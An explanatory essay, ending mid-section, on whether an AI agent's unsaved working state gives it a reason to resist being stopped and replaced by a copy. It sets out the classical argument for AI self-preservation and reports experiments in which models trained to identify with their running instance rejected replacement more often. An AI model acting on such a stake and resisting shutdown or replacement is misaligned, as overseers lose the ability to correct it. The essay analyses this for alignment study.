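# Unsaved working state and whether handing off an AI agent's task removes its stake in continuing

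## Background: copies, self-preservation and the argument from unfinished work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running programs, reading the results and choosing the next step until the task is finished. Suppose a software company gives an agent a large codebase with several hundred failing tests and asks it to repair the code. After two days, the agent has traced most of the failures to one module that handles dates, has tried two fixes that broke other things, and has moved about half of the affected files to a third design. The engineer in charge then tells the agent that at six o'clock she will stop it and start a fresh copy of the same model on the job.

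Handing the task to a copy may not set back the agent's goal of a working codebase at all, since the copy is exactly as capable, or it may lose most of two days' work, since the copy has no information about the date module. Both answers belong to an older debate about whether AI systems will resist shutdown, and choosing between them requires defining some terms.

### What stops when an agent stops

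Model weights are the trained numbers that every copy of a model shares. They carry its general abilities, such as knowledge of programming languages, and in ordinary use they do not change while the model works. An instance is one running copy, working on one task with its own context. What the repair agent has learned about the date module is therefore stored outside the weights, mostly in its transcript. The transcript is the full sequence of instructions, model outputs and tool results from that instance's work.

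A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, has to run its tools, manage its context and store its files. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a service with three separate parts: the harness, a sandbox in which the model can run code and edit files, and a session, which is a log of everything that has happened. In Anthropic's earlier design, all three shared one container (an isolated environment on a server), and when a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers described this as having adopted a "pet", system administrators' term for a machine they cannot risk losing, as opposed to "cattle", which they can swap freely. The redesign moved the log outside the container, so that when a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event.

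An instance can be a pet or cattle in much the same way, and the following terms help describe which it is. An instance's working state is everything its further work depends on that a fresh copy of the model would lack. A checkpoint is a stored record of working state from which execution can resume. Compaction replaces a long transcript with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Long jobs often need it because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A handoff passes unfinished work, with some record of it, to another instance, called the successor. An instance is substitutable if a successor would serve the goal equally well.

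"Stopping" an agent also covers several different events:

- A pause: the same instance resumes later. The engineer freezes the repair job overnight to free up servers.
- A replacement: a successor continues. This is the engineer's plan above, and the successor might receive the whole transcript, a page of notes or nothing.
- A cancellation: nobody continues. The company drops the codebase.
- A correction: the work continues toward a different goal. The company decides that it wants the date module deleted, with no further repairs.

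A pause, a cancellation, a correction and a replacement affect the agent's goal very differently. A pause delays the repairs by a few hours. A cancellation prevents all the remaining repairs, and the ease of copying the model doesn't help, because nobody runs the copies. After a correction, a successor with a perfect record of the first two days would only be better equipped to delete the module. Replacement is the case where the outcome depends on how much the successor inherits. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios in which agents face decisions about themselves, draws similar distinctions. It treats accepting shutdown, handing work to a replacement and accepting retraining as separate decisions, and it separates a short pause from permanent deletion within shutdown requests.

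### Why almost any goal favours staying on

According to the classical argument for self-preservation, an agent will resist being turned off because that would stop it from pursuing its goal, even if nobody programmed in a wish to live. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), using the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it gives a very low score to any action that allows this and will act to prevent it. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) used the word "drives" for such tendencies, which operate unless something explicitly contradicts them.

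The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is first on his list of these aims. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can, in many scenarios, make that goal more likely to be achieved if it still exists. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, meaning that survival serves a further goal, even if it places no value on survival itself.

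Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Such reasons imply nothing about feelings, and neither does an instance's stake in continuing, which is how much worse its goal can be expected to fare if someone interrupts the instance than if the instance continues.

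Omohundro's robot tries to win as many games as possible and is never finished, whereas the repair agent's work on the codebase has an end. Once the tests pass, the goal gives the agent little reason to keep running, though it may still give some. Bostrom observes that an agent whose whole goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had really made 32 if it had nothing better to do. But rechecking quickly becomes less useful, so an agent with a bounded task has most to lose while the task is unfinished.

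Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the classical argument in three steps. Self-preservation would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and so they are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent can have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and what serves one goal may work against the set as a whole. The repair agent, for instance, presumably also has the goal of doing what the engineer asks. The objection is fair. A reason to keep running is one consideration among others, so an agent may have such a reason and still shut down without resisting. But the objection doesn't challenge the first step, which researchers have since proved in various forms for idealised agents and which motivates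 experiments on stopping real ones.

### The objection from copying

The chess robot's predicament depends on there being only one robot. If an identical machine is ready to continue playing chess, switching off the first sets back its goal little or not at all.

Bostrom noticed this in the same paper, directly after the argument for self-preservation, in a passage on why agents would protect the content of their goals, which Bostrom considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software agents can easily switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves, and for them, Bostrom writes, preserving the self as a particular implementation or physical object "need not be an important instrumental value". For such agents, the continuity of the goal might count as a key aspect of survival. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, an online community's encyclopedia, describes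 a more extreme case in which two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one may determine that it should destroy itself and leave the other to pursue them.

Bostrom's remark is narrower than the objection people might build on it. An exact duplicate of the repair agent would include its transcript, with the diagnosis and both failed fixes. The engineer is instead starting a fresh copy, with the same weights but an empty transcript. Being able to copy a model at will makes its general abilities easy to replace, but does not by itself reproduce anything the instance has found out since the job began.

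*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for the actions of AI agents, raises a similar point. It asks whether a model would have escaped its developer if its weights leaked. Perhaps it would not have, because the thing with a coherent set of goals may need memory and context as well as the weights. The paper adds that an agent's goals might be indexical, which means that they refer to the agent itself. The goal "that I finish the repairs" is indexical, unlike the goal "that the repairs get finished". If the agent's goal is indexical, a copy's success would not satisfy it, however complete the handoff. Ordinary task goals are presumably not indexical, since the company does not care which instance fixes its code, and the arguments below assume this.

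Omohundro answered the objection differently. He argued that when many copies of a system are running, the loss of any one becomes "less catastrophic", but each will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This argument is strongest when the others are different systems. A copy with the same weights starts with the same dispositions, so an agent has less reason to doubt the copy's commitment. It still has some reason, because a language-model agent gets its particular task from its instructions, and a successor working from a garbled version of them would pursue something else.

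How a model responds to being replaced can also depend on what it takes itself to be, apart from what its goal needs. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights, the running instance or the goal. In one scenario, which resembles the engineer's message, a maintainer proposes to end the running process and let a new one with the same weights take over. Versions trained to identify with the running instance rejected this 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models. Versions trained to identify with their goal approved handing over to an identical deployment 95% of the time, against 47% for the untrained models. In these scenarios, the work would go equally well either way. A model can therefore object to a replacement that would not set back its goal, so a refusal alone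 is poor evidence of a stake in continuing.

### The two arguments

We can state the premises for the claim that the repair agent's goal does lose something. We call this the argument from working state.

- W1. Finishing the task serves the instance's goal.
- W2. The instance holds working state that a fresh copy of the model lacks.
- W3. So the goal can be expected to fare worse if the instance ends than if it continues.
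- W4. So the instance has an instrumental reason to avoid ending.

The handoff reply accepts all this for an instance that simply vanishes, and then points out that it need not simply vanish.

- H1. The instance or its harness can save the working state and pass it on.
- H2. A successor that has the state serves the goal equally well.
- H3. So the reason in W4 disappears.

W3 follows from W2 only if the state is also useful for the rest of the job and hard to rebuild. A fresh copy could reread the code and find the date module again, in which case the loss to the goal is the time and money this takes, plus some chance that the copy never finds the module. If the diagnosis is wrong, the state may do harm, in which case a fresh start would be an improvement and the stake would be negative. W3 is best read as a claim about typical cases in the middle of long tasks, where the size of the stake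 varies from one task to the next.

On the other side, H1 has considerable engineering support. The session log in Anthropic's service records every model call, tool call and result, and according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, this is enough to reconstruct a whole run at any point. But H1 is only the claim that someone *can* save the state. The agent's stake in continuing shrinks only to the extent that it can expect a handoff, and an engineer who promises a fresh copy without mentioning the log leaves open whether one will happen. In the meantime, the agent's goal gives it a reason to write things down before six o'clock, which is much less worrying than a reason to keep running.

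H2 is more demanding than H1, because a successor might resume the work easily but do it slightly worse or more slowly. The reason in W4 would then be weaker but would not disappear. H3 requires that only the unsaved state gave the instance a reason to continue. Even if that is true of replacements, the reply doesn't apply to a cancellation, where there is no successor.

The next three sections examine W2 and the step from it to W3. They cover what a running instance holds, how its knowledge compares with skills useful at only one firm, and how to measure the stake. The sections on checkpoints and on summaries or notes then discuss H1 and H2, and the section on reasons that survive a good handoff discusses H3. The experiments on interrupted agents are evidence about whether models act on the reason in W4.

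## What a running instance holds that a fresh copy lacks

W2, the premise that an instance holds working state a fresh copy lacks, is plainly true of the repair agent at half past five on its second day. Its transcript runs to several hundred thousand words of code, test results and reasoning. Tests are still running in its sandbox. It has a login to the company's issue tracker, and it has asked one of the engineer's colleagues whether any customer still depends on the old date format. These items are in different places, and ending the instance affects each of them differently.

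### An inventory

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and listed the live state of a session as prompts, tool outputs, attention cache and artifacts such as files. The attention cache stores intermediate results from reading the transcript, so the model doesn't have to reread everything before each new word. The table below adds more items. "Recomputable" means someone could rebuild the item from what survives, and "copyable" means someone with access could duplicate it directly.

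| Item | Where it resides | Does a fresh copy have it? | Recomputable, copyable or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Storage run by the harness or the model's provider | No | Copyable; a rerun of the job would produce a different one |
| Attention cache | Memory of the machines running the model | No | Recomputable from the transcript, and copyable |
| Hidden or discarded reasoning | In the transcript, sometimes encrypted; nowhere after deletion | No | Copyable while it exists, neither afterwards |
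| Random-number state | The program that picks each word | No, it starts its own | Copyable |
| Pending steps and permissions | The harness | No | Copyable; partly recomputable from a log |
| Files | The sandbox's disk | Only in the same sandbox | Copyable |
| Running processes | The sandbox's memory | Only in the same sandbox | Copyable with special tools; often recomputable by running the command again |
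| Logins | The harness or sandbox, and the outside service | Usually not | Depends on the service, which can refuse a copied login |
| Open requests and promises | Other people and outside services, with a record in the transcript | It inherits them without the record | The record is copyable, the other party's side neither |
| Memory notes | Files outside the model | Only if the harness loads them | Copyable |
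| Weights changed during the task | The machines running the model | No, it has the original weights | Copyable; recomputable only by repeating the training |

Much of what a running instance holds lies outside the model. Chang and colleagues recorded sandboxes that used up to 28 GB of memory in a single session. They also examined 178,799 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that many sat idle for minutes to hours between steps while still holding their state. A serving system that treats an idle session as finished loses the state needed to resume it.

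Files and processes at least belong to whoever runs the sandbox. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this local state from remote state, which an outside service owns and the agent can read or change only through that service's interface. The repair agent's entries in the issue tracker are remote state. Stopping the instance doesn't delete them, and a fresh copy with a login could read them. The login is typically a short string that anyone with access could copy, but the service may let it expire or reject it from another machine, and the company may not want one agent to pass it to another. Someone at the company can usually issue a new one in a minute or two.

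Promises and open requests also outlast the instance. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a shop in a simulated marketplace. It has to apply for regulatory approvals early enough to get them in time, and answer buyers' questions promptly. Buyers and competitors keep acting and shipments keep moving even when the agent does nothing. If someone swapped in a fresh copy halfway through, the applications and unanswered questions would still be there, but the copy would have to discover them. Similarly, the repair agent's successor might receive the message "yes, two customers do" without knowing what the question was.

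### Four meanings of "unsaved"

People who call an agent's working state "unsaved" may have any of four properties in mind:

- Nobody has written it to storage yet. A power cut would erase the attention cache and the memory of the test run.
- Nobody can express it in words. The model may treat some edits to the date module as riskier than others because of patterns in its internal numbers that no sentence in the transcript describes.
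- Nobody else has it. A complete log of the session may sit on a disk where no successor will ever read it.
- Nobody can copy it. A login that works from only one machine is an example.

State can have some of these properties without the others. The attention cache is unwritten and wordless, but a program can copy it byte for byte. The session log is written in words and easy to copy, but a successor can't use it until someone hands it over. For a planned replacement, the important question is whether the successor will have the state, and being wordless or unwritten matters only if it prevents that.

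An agent may have a feel for a codebase that it could never fully write down, but if the model's weights are fixed, that feel doesn't have to end with the instance. A person's feel for their work often does end with them, because what they can't put into words is hard to pass on (the next section takes up that comparison).

### Why rereading the transcript rebuilds the rest

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network computes a long list of numbers, layer by layer, and at each layer it can draw on the numbers for earlier tokens. From the list for the latest token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the transcript, and the cycle repeats. In symbols:

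P(next token) = f(W, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here W stands for the weights and x₁ to xₜ for the tokens so far, including the instructions and every tool result. Nothing else enters the calculation. The function treats tokens this instance wrote the same way as tokens someone pasted in, so two copies with the same weights and tokens compute the same probabilities.

Suppose the repair agent has become wary of one file and would add extra tests before touching it, although nothing in the transcript mentions this. The wariness consists of patterns in the numbers that the model computes from the transcript. Another copy that reads the same transcript computes the same patterns, and they have the same effect on what it does next. The wariness therefore carries over even if nobody has described it or knows that it exists.

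The attention cache builds up over the whole run, but a fresh copy can recompute it from the same tokens. For each token and layer, the cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model computes both by multiplying the token's internal numbers at that layer by fixed weight matrices, and then rotates the key by an amount that depends on the token's position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache "carries no additional information". To check this, they generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models, and the outputs matched exactly. The models were small (at most 4 billion parameters) and the outputs were short, but the derivation depends on the architecture and not on size.

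The text can also be computed from the model's internal numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, two different texts never produce exactly the same internal numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that these conditions hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. So, in principle, a full record of the internal numbers and a full transcript contain the same information.

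Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, drops a session's cache after a period of inactivity to make room for others, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When the user comes back, the model has to read the transcript again. An instance that waits overnight for an answer thus resumes the same way a successor would get up to date. Rereading uses some of the user's allowance, and InfoQ (2026) reports an Anthropic engineer's example of a 900,000-token session in which the first message after an idle hour would use up a significant share of it. But rereading is much faster than redoing the work, because the tools need not run again and a model can process existing text in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading throughput is often three to five times writing throughput.

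### Rounding errors and random draws

On real hardware, the probabilities are only approximately the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

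The company sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times, with the sampler set to always pick the most probable token. In theory all the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. They agreed for the first 102 tokens and then split, when 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because of other people's traffic. A server processes requests in batches, the batch size depends on how busy it is, and common software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When the engineers replaced these routines with ones that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, although generation was slower (42 seconds against 26 in a separate speed test).

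Rounding changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied, but a long run contains many near-ties. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show an example where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's score on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its score on that test did not vary.

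In a handoff, the successor rereads the transcript to rebuild a cache that the original built token by token. Studies appear to conflict on whether this changes the output. Qasim and colleagues found identical outputs, but their proof assumes that both calculations perform their operations in the same order, which real software often does not do. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared 31,500 pairs of runs with and without a cache in 16-bit arithmetic, and every pair diverged within 128 tokens. When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed in 600 examples per model. The difference between a cached and a reread transcript is therefore rounding, and it contains nothing the agent has learned about its task.

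Engineers can remove the variation between runs on the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of chip, in which all outputs and internal scores matched bit for bit. Small deviations remained across chip types. Changing the number format matters more. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model's outputs in two 16-bit formats agreed only 41% of the time, although repeats in the same format always agreed. A successor on a differently configured server may therefore word things differently and, over a long job, may take a different approach.

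This gives the original a reason to prefer its own continuation only if rereading makes the work worse on average, because the original is subject to the same variation. If the engineer changed her mind and let it run past six, its next steps would also depend on how busy the server was, so there is no single continuation that the original would have produced and a successor would miss. Chodavarapu and Xu got more correct answers with the cache in eight of nine conditions, but they cut answers off at 128 tokens and no condition scored above 6.6%, so this is poor evidence about real work.

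Karvonen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to what a successor does. One machine generated a text, and a second read it and computed which token it would have chosen at each point. The two agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

That test also required matching the random draws. Agents usually run with some randomness, so they don't always choose the most probable token. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a stored value, the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. The generator's position in its sequence also matters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions software that skips the random draw when only one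 candidate token remains, which can leave a second machine at a different position in the sequence.

A running instance has random-number state that a fresh copy lacks. That state has no value for the goal, since new random draws are as good on average as the old ones would have been.

### Reasoning that the harness hides or drops

Rereading works only if the successor gets the same tokens, and the visible text of an agent's work often omits some. Current models write out reasoning before they act, and providers often handle that reasoning differently from the rest of the text. The blogger McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and found a 600-character signature but no text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and the user's program sends the signature back unchanged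 with later requests.

Encrypted reasoning is written in words and stored, and the user can copy it, but only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on some Claude models, each block of reasoning is tied to everything before it, including the system's instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. If a developer edits that earlier text, affected accounts should expect an error, according to Anthropic's support pages. Dropping the block lets the request go through, but then the model doesn't see that reasoning. An engineer who tidies up the repair agent's transcript before handing it over could therefore lose some of the agent's reasoning.

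Other reasoning disappears while the instance is still running. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that whether reasoning from earlier turns stays available depends on the model, and another version of the page describes automatic removal. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why", and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic gives no measurement of the damage, and for most of that period a separate change had also reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Still, the case suggests that to work well, an agent needs the reasons behind its actions as well as a record of the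 actions and their results.

In these sessions, the same instance lost part of its working state without any handoff, even though it kept the same files and messages. Once the service has removed a passage and rebuilt the cache without it, the running instance has no more access to the passage than a successor would. Discarded reasoning therefore distinguishes the running instance from a successor only briefly, from when the model writes it until the service drops it.

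### Models that learn during the task

All of this assumes that W stays fixed, as it does for the agents that companies now sell. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) relies on this fact in a statistical method for estimating how much an agent chooses its analysis based on the results it gives. The method resets the agent and reruns it many times on parts of the data. This works because each run starts from the same point and differs only in the data and the random draws. Some harnesses let a model keep notes from one run to the next, but these notes are stored outside the model and reach it as more text. A successor that receives the same notes is in the same position.

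The transcript would not be enough if the model's weights changed during the job. Suppose the company trained the repair agent every evening on that day's work, turning W into a new set of weights, W′. A fresh copy with the original weights could read the whole transcript and still compute different probabilities, because part of what the agent had learned would be in W′ and not in the text. Someone could rebuild W′ to within rounding error by repeating the same training steps in the same order, with the same data and random choices, but only if the data still existed.

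Such learning would make W2 true in a stronger sense, since the transcript would no longer be enough to recreate the state. The state could still be copied, because W′ is a set of numbers that an engineer can save to disk and load into a successor. If the provider built the changes into the model it serves to everyone, even a fresh copy would have them. The state would end with the instance only if the changes existed in one machine's memory and nobody saved them or kept what was needed to repeat the training.

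### What would vanish at half past five

If the engineer stopped the repair agent now and started a fresh copy in the same sandbox without the transcript, the files would still be there, half of them in the new design. The copy could inspect them and infer some of the plan. It would lack the following:

- the diagnosis that most failures come from the date module;
- the two failed fixes and what each of them broke, unless the version history happens to show it;
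- the reasons for the third design, and any unspoken caution that the model would compute from the full record;
- the fact that a question to a colleague is still open;
- the login, if the harness held it;
- whatever the agent was writing at that moment.

If the engineer deleted the sandbox as well, the test run would end and any edits that existed only there would be lost. If she kept the sandbox and gave the copy the exact transcript, including the encrypted reasoning, the copy would lack only the login, the half-written step and the random-number state. The model would also need to read the transcript once to rebuild its cache. A new login and a repeated step might take a few minutes. The diagnosis and the record of failed fixes took most of two days to produce, but they are text, so the copy would have them in the transcript.

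## How far the comparison with firm-specific human capital holds

When an experienced employee leaves, an equally qualified newcomer usually does the job less well for a while. Replacing the repair agent with a fresh copy seems similar, because the two have equal abilities but only the original has spent two days with the codebase. Economists and software engineers have long studied the human case, so it is a natural source of evidence for W3, the premise that the goal fares worse if the instance ends. But people are hard to replace for several reasons, some of which don't apply to software.

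### General and specific skills

Human capital is economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive. In 1962, Gary Becker divided it into two kinds. General human capital, such as knowing a common programming language, raises a worker's output at many firms. Firm-specific human capital raises it only at the worker's present firm. An example is knowing which of the firm's programs break when someone changes the date format.

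Suppose a programmer's work is worth €60,000 a year to her employer but would be worth only €50,000 at any other firm, because she wouldn't know that firm's systems. A newcomer with the same qualifications would also produce €50,000 of work a year in her present job, and would accept that as a wage. Her knowledge of her employer's systems is therefore worth €10,000 a year, but only while she stays.

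Her wage decides who gains from this. At €50,000, the employer keeps the whole difference, and at €60,000 she does. Becker expected the two sides to share it, because a side that gained nothing would have no reason to continue. At €54,000, she earns €4,000 more than she could elsewhere, and the employer gets €6,000 more than it would from a newcomer. By contrast, if she learned a general skill that made her work worth €5,000 more at every firm, other firms would bid for her, and most of the gain would end up in her wage.

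If she leaves, she and her employer together lose €10,000 a year until the newcomer catches up, and the employer also has to find and train that person.

The repair agent's general human capital is in its weights, and every copy has it. Its working state is more specific than Becker's firm-specific capital, because knowing about two failed date fixes is of little use in another job at the same company. The two kinds of capital are also more clearly separated in the agent than in people. A replacement programmer may be better or worse than the last one, while a fresh copy of the agent is exactly as able as the original and takes no time to recruit.

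### Naur's case against documentation

An employer might try to avoid the loss by asking the programmer to write down everything she knows. This might fail because people have what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about software. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of their program, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this understanding a theory. Someone who has the theory of a program can not only work on it but also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

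Naur says such a programmer knows three things beyond what the documents contain: how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program when someone needs something new. Knowing how to change it requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can for resemblances between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

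The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have ruined its simple design. Each time, group A saw the problem at once and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

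Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", so newcomers have to work alongside people who already have the theory. Once all of those people have gone, he thinks a new team should usually discard the program and solve the problem afresh. He also says employers must stop thinking of programmers as easily replaceable components. If the same reasoning applies to the repair agent, it would be an argument for keeping the instance that did the work.

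The evidence is anecdotal, though, and the compiler story doesn't quite show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. The documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, reads the case as a problem of salience, in which group B had the same information as group A but could not tell which parts mattered. If so, better documents could have helped by directing readers to those parts.

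As the software engineer Sean Goedecke has objected, programmers also revive abandoned systems all the time, and he calls Naur "dead wrong" on this point. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) quotes the objection and replies that Naur meant something more philosophical: a newcomer can learn an unfamiliar codebase but cannot recover the original thinking behind it, because no text fully represents that thinking. This may well be the right reading of Naur, but it makes the argument much less relevant to an instance's stake. The repair agent's goal requires only that a successor get the tests to pass as reliably and as soon as the original instance would, not that it think the same thoughts about the date module. The part of Naur's argument that still applies is that building a theory to fit an existing program is slow and the result may not match the code.

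### Where an agent's understanding is kept

Some of Naur's readers deny that a language model could have a theory of a program. Ratfactor's *Naur vs LLMs* argues that models learn from what people write when they build theories, and that this writing can never be the theory itself. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, answers that anyone can watch agents build theories, because their logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, attempts to confirm them and revisions. Whether an agent has a stake in continuing doesn't depend on who is right. If what the repair agent worked out earlier would make its later steps go better, losing it would set back the agent's goal, whether or not it counts as a theory.

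Goedecke's larger worry is that agents can't keep their theories and must start from scratch in every session. In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) takes Naur's view to imply that the human programmer has to carry the theory, since the model learns nothing during a session. Burke then describes a rival tradition, Donald Knuth's literate programming, in which the author writes the program and a prose explanation of it together, and builds a tool for agents based on it.

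In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) quotes Naur's verdict on documentation and replies, "We claim the opposite." Monperrus argues that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so any lasting understanding of a program has to be stored outside them, mostly in the code. Logs of 29,260 agent sessions, all from one developer, support the paper's wider case for code as a store of knowledge. In the Claude Code sessions, at least 28% of the lines that agents saved belonged to edits containing a number or name that had first appeared when the agent ran something. Agents therefore save a good deal of what they discover in files, where a successor can find it.

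In the same logs, about 26% of the lines of code that the agents wrote were in throwaway programs, which they ran once to find something out and never saved. A successor that has the repository but not the transcript gets the answers only where the agent used them in something it saved. Monperrus also concedes that the reasons behind a choice can't be executed. They have to go into comments, which no test checks. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) agrees with Naur that source code doesn't capture why a program is built as it is. For example, the repair agent removed its two failed fixes, so the final code has no record of them.

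A smaller demonstration is consistent with Naur's advice, though it may seem to count against him. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding agent generated from a 926-word specification could then implement the same specification correctly from scratch. Naur recommended the same course for a program whose original programmers have gone, which is to solve the problem again without the old text. The demonstration shows that an agent can do this with little effort when a short document states what the program should do. But the company with the failing tests wants to keep its codebase, and no specification lists the faults in the date module.

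### Writing down what nobody wrote down

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested whether an agent working in a repository can recover programmers' understanding that is missing from it and put that understanding into words. They use "tacit knowledge" for business rules, conventions and unwritten agreements between parts of a program, which developers pick up through practice and rarely record. This is a weaker notion than Polanyi's, since such knowledge could be written down.

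An agent initially solved 19.1% of a set of specialised programming tasks. Giving it the source code of each solution's dependencies raised that rate by a fifth, and adding its own summaries of that code raised it by only 4.8%. In one failure, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. Among other requirements, the function had to register itself in a shared directory used by other components, but nothing in the repository stated this. The agent never looked for the rule because it had no sign that one existed.

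PRAXIS has the agent practise first. The system removes the body of an existing function, asks the agent to rewrite it, and runs both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct its version. The system then turns these attempts into short notes, each with a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score. It attaches the notes to the relevant functions and to other functions that depend on those, and shows the notes to any later agent that opens that code.

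With these notes, the success rate rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. When Jiang and colleagues extracted notes directly from the source code, without practice, the rate was 27.5%, which is about two thirds of the same gain. They take this as confirmation that nobody can recover tacit knowledge by analysing source code, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The percentages imply 131 tasks, so practice made a difference of six tasks.

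In a further test, the system also took notes from the agents' records of real tasks and passed them to later tasks in the same field. Results improved in most fields and stayed the same in one. A successor to the repair agent would need something close to these notes, and the results suggest that an instance's record contains lessons that help other instances even in condensed form. However, the practice runs had a working original to compare each attempt with, and the repair agent does not, because no working version of the date module exists yet.

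### What firms lose when a worker dies

Employees who resign often give notice and explain their work before they leave. A sudden death allows no handoff, so it is the closest human equivalent of an instance that is lost along with its transcript. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied about 34,000 such deaths in German social security records. They limited the sample to firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees and to workers under 65 who had not had a hospital stay or a long sick leave in the previous five years. They paired each firm with a similar one where a comparable worker had not died, and compared how pay and hiring changed in the two groups.

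After a worker died, the remaining workers' pay rose by about €187, or 0.7%, in the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Summed over all coworkers and five years, the increase came to €4,241, about 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. The death would have made no difference to the remaining workers if the firm could have hired someone just as good at no cost, so firms apparently put more value on the people who already knew the work. Firms were also slow to replace the dead worker, hiring an extra 0.40 workers on average in the first year and 0.23 in the second.

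Jäger and colleagues used these responses in an economic model to estimate what it costs a firm to replace a worker. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of a year's salary, or roughly €21,000 to €88,000 for the average worker in the sample. In surveys, employers usually report hiring and training costs of about one month's pay.

Some details fit Becker's explanation. Pay rose more among coworkers in the dead worker's own line of work, who were presumably best able to fill in. The increase lasted beyond the first year only when the dead worker had been with the firm for more than ten years. But the cost estimates combine lost knowledge with the difficulty of finding candidates and the expense of keeping the remaining staff, and the researchers had no suitable data on the firms' output. A company that starts a fresh copy of a model doesn't need to find candidates. The study is good evidence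 that losing an insider without warning is costly, but it doesn't show what share of the cost would remain for an agent.

### Better handoffs between hospital doctors

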